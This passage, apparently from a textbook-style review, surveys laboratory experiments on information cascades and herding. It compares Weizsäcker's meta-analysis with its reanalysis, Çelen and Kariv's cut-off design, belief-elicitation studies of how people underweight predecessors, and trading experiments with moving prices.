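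People in longer lines follow the theory less closely. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree and colleagues tested lines of 20 and 40 people. Cascades formed, collapsed and formed again. When a new cascade replaced an old one, the change was more often from the wrong state to the right one than the reverse. This correction was possible because some participants kept acting on signals that contradicted the cascade.

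### How often do people follow others when it pays?

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker 2010) pools 13 such experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. This is enough data to estimate how often a signal was wrong among people who had the same signal and had seen the same choices. When it was wrong more than half the time, they should have gone against it, but most people stuck with it. The average participant abandoned their signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, rather than 1 to 1.

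Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out a flaw in Weizsäcker's method. Many situations occurred only a few times, so the share of wrong signals in the data depended partly on luck. Participants knew how reliable the signals were, but not how the draws would turn out. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues therefore recalculated the odds from the true reliability and estimated only people's behaviour from the data. Their 30,683 decisions overlap with Weizsäcker's by about 95 percent.

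| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Followed others when it paid to do so | 44% | 60% |
| Odds against the signal at which half the people abandon it | 2.1 : 1 | 1.6 : 1 |

To check the size of the problem, they simulated players who knew the correct odds and made only small mistakes. Measured by the original method, these players chose correctly only 61 percent of the time when they should have gone against their signal, compared with 88 percent when measured with the true reliabilities.

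The bias shrinks but doesn't disappear. Participants followed their own signal 92 percent of the time when that was best, but followed others only 60 percent of the time when they should have. Their losses were modest, though, as they earned 87 percent of the best possible payoff when following others was best and 93 percent otherwise. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also report one experiment of their own, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias was close to zero, so practice may remove much of it.

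Some people may stick to their own signals to help those who choose after them. March, a co-author of that comment, compared participants whose choices were visible to later participants with others whose choices stayed private. When the gain from herding was fairly small, the visible participants went against their own signals less often, and so revealed more to those who came after. Long cascades in this experiment built up a good deal of public information. There is evidence that people also follow others too much. *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* describes four experiments on what leads people to herd besides Bayesian reasoning. In a field experiment that Bikhchandani and colleagues cite, traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

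### Asking for the cut-off itself

A guess shows only whether the signal was above or below a cut-off. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) had participants choose the cut-off before they saw their signals. The computer then chose each participant's action by comparing the signal with the cut-off. Signals were equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. Action A was right if the sum of everybody's signals was positive, and action B if it was negative.

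The signals have the MLRP, since a higher signal makes a positive sum more likely. Because the signals determine the state, they are not independent given the state, and the rational cut-offs are easy to work out. If the first person chose A, their signal was between 0 and 10, with an expected value of 5. The second person should then choose A unless their own signal is below −5.

| Earlier choices | Rational cut-off for the next person |
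|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | −5 |
| A, A | −7.5 |
| A, A, A | −8.75 |
| A, B | 2.5 |

Each further A halves the distance between the cut-off and −10, but the cut-off never reaches −10, so a herd can form but a cascade can't. A choice of B after one A outweighs that A, as the overturning principle requires. The procedure also lets an experimenter distinguish herds from cascades. Someone who sets a cut-off of −10 will choose A whatever the signal, and so is in a cascade. Someone who sets −7 and draws a 3 has joined the herd, but would have chosen B with a signal below −7.

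Participants' cut-offs moved too little. Çelen and Kariv wrote that participants "tend to undervalue sharply" the first person's decision. Their statistical model, which allows for mistakes by earlier participants, also implies that people put too little weight on others' choices relative to their own signals. Early participants' choices were informative because they relied heavily on their own signals, but later participants didn't make full use of those choices.

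The design can't test whether people would follow a cut-off rule on their own, because it only let them answer with a single cut-off.

### Stating a probability

Experimenters can also learn more than a yes or a no by asking people for a probability. In *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2018) asked 119 students in London to predict whether a good was worth 0 or 100. Most were in groups of ten, and the rest in groups of four. Each student drew a green or a red ball, whose color indicated the correct value with probability 0.7 (up to 0.71 in some sessions), and stated the percentage chance that the value was 100. Payment fell with the square of the error, so students did best by stating their true beliefs. Everyone after the first person answered twice, once after seeing the earlier statements and again after seeing their own ball.

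The signals are binary, so the MLRP again holds automatically. But the range of answers is nearly continuous, so rational participants would reveal their signals exactly, as Banerjee's forecasters do. The last statement would then contain all the information in the earlier ones, so nobody would need to look further back.

Participants' answers moved in the wrong direction after their own ball only about 6 percent of the time, so the direction of their responses was as monotone as the theory requires. Angrisani and colleagues estimated how much weight the typical answer put on each signal, where 1 is the weight under Bayes' rule and 2 is the weight of two independent signals. The weight on a person's own ball was close to 1. The weight on each predecessor's ball, which participants had to infer from the statements, was 0.49 (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.71). Under Bayes' rule,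 a green ball multiplies the odds by 7/3, or about 2.33, but with a weight of 0.49, a statement that revealed a green ball multiplied them by only about 1.5.

The weights did not depend significantly on a predecessor's place in line. This counts against the idea that people mistake copied choices for new evidence. In the most extreme theory of that kind, the tenth person would count the first person's signal 256 times. A control group of 30 students who saw several balls themselves gave them all equal weight, so the discount was a response to other people's judgement, not to the order in which evidence arrived.

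Angrisani and colleagues review two other experiments that limit how far one can generalise. In 2004, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that participants failed to realise that their predecessors had been influenced by others, although these participants also put too little weight on each choice. In 2015, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker gave people the easier task of adding up signals, and a large share did exactly what the theory predicts. Much of the distrust may therefore be explained by how difficult the task is, or how difficult people think it was for others.

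Payoffs were only slightly below the rational benchmark. Participants earned 96 percent of it in the first position, where they had nobody to learn from, and around 90 percent in the last positions.

Underweighting others might even help a crowd that has only two actions. In the opening example, a lead of two high actions outweighs one low signal. If everyone gave others' actions a weight of 0.49, a lead of two would not quite be enough, so people would follow their own signals until the lead reached three. The chance of a wrong herd would then fall from 1/5 to 1/9. This result is sensitive to the weight, since a lead of two would still be enough at any weight between one half and one.

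### Losing trust in a predecessor

*Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment* (De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues, 2018) focuses on the second person in line. It uses some of the same sessions, so its results are not independent evidence, but it adds new treatments and recruited 323 students in all.

The first person's statement was on the wrong side of 50 for the ball they saw only 3.5 percent of the time. Any statement above 50 should therefore have led the second person to say 69, compared with 70 after seeing a green ball directly. How far above 50 it was should not have mattered, because every ball was equally reliable, but the second person's first answer did depend on it.

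| First person's statement | Median weight on it | Weight if people ignored how extreme it was |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 66.7 | 0.48 | about 1 |
| 66.7 to 83.4 | 0.89 | about 1 |
| above 83.4 | 1.31 | about 1 |

Observers treated bold statements as stronger evidence than timid ones. That would make sense if the signals had differed in quality, but they were all of the same quality.

The second person then drew a ball. Under Bayes' rule, the ball multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the person believed before. The median weight people gave the ball was 0.96 when it agreed with their first answer and 1.70 when it disagreed. Someone who had said 70 and then drew a red ball should have gone back to 50, but a weight of 1.70 takes them down to about 36. The asymmetry did not appear in a control treatment in which one person drew both balls.

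De Filippis and colleagues think that the second person starts out willing to believe that their predecessor understood the task, but that a ball contradicting the predecessor's statement makes this seem less likely. The second person then discards the statement and relies on their own ball. A Bayesian may also trust the predecessor less after a contrary ball, but the ball must still change the odds by the same factor, because the ball doesn't depend on whether the predecessor was competent.

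To test this explanation, they asked 56 other participants for the probability that the predecessor had seen a green ball. Someone who said 90 percent should lower that only to about 87 percent after drawing a red ball. Instead, when participants drew a ball that went against their first answer, their most common new answer was 50 percent. When the ball agreed with their first answer, their new answers matched Bayes' rule well.

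The asymmetry also appeared in a further treatment that is closer to the continuous models. Each person's ball had its own probability of being right, drawn at random between 0.5 and 1 and known only to that person. Together, the ball and this probability amount to one signal from the earlier family with densities 2s and 2 − 2s, which has the strict MLRP and gives unbounded beliefs.

### Trading with a moving price

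In theory, informed traders should never herd in a market where the asset has two possible values and the price adjusts to the trades. Cipriani and Guarino tested this in *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market* (2005). Participants received binary signals and took turns to buy, sell or stay out, while a market maker adjusted the price after each trade. They seldom herded, as predicted. But some ignored their signal and chose not to trade, which the theory can't explain, and as a result the price didn't reflect their information.

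In 2009 Cipriani and Guarino repeated the test with financial professionals, who said what they would do after each signal they might receive, which showed whether their choices depended on the signal. Herding was again rare when the asset had two possible values, though some professionals traded against the crowd. In a second treatment, as in Avery and Zemsky's model, the asset's value might not have changed, and the signals lacked the MLRP. Herding became more common, as predicted, but less common than the theory implied.

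In a 2012 experiment, Park and Sgroi varied the shape of the signals, with three possible price movements. Participants chose when to trade and made more than 2,000 trades. Herding and contrarian trading were less frequent than predicted, but more frequent than in experiments with a fixed trading order. People with extreme signals traded first. Among the rest, those whose signals favoured contrarian trading traded before those whose signals favoured herding.

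These experiments come closest to testing what the MLRP adds, because two-value experiments satisfy it automatically, while three-value signals may not. But they test which traders switch sides in a market where the moving price keeps trades informative. They don't test whether a crowd choosing at fixed prices can find the right action in a middle state.

### What short lines can't show

Angrisani and colleagues note that lines of four or ten people are too short to study convergence. Their participants got closer to the rational benchmark over time. In one treatment, 33 percent of stated beliefs at the fourth position were within 5 points of the benchmark, and in the other treatments, 44 percent of those at the tenth position were. But the theorems about bounded and unbounded beliefs apply to much longer histories, and they depend on rare signals that a session with ten students will almost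 never produce.

More participants would not solve this, because people make mistakes. In the earlier example with linear densities, a low action after ten high ones had probability 0.0039 in the low state and 0.0013 in the high state. It was three times as likely in the low state, which made it strong evidence. If people also chose low by mistake 3.5 percent of the time, the rate at which the students' first statements went the wrong way, a low action would be only about 1.07 times as likely in the low state as in the high one. Almost every dissenter would have made a mistake, so a rational observer would ignore them.
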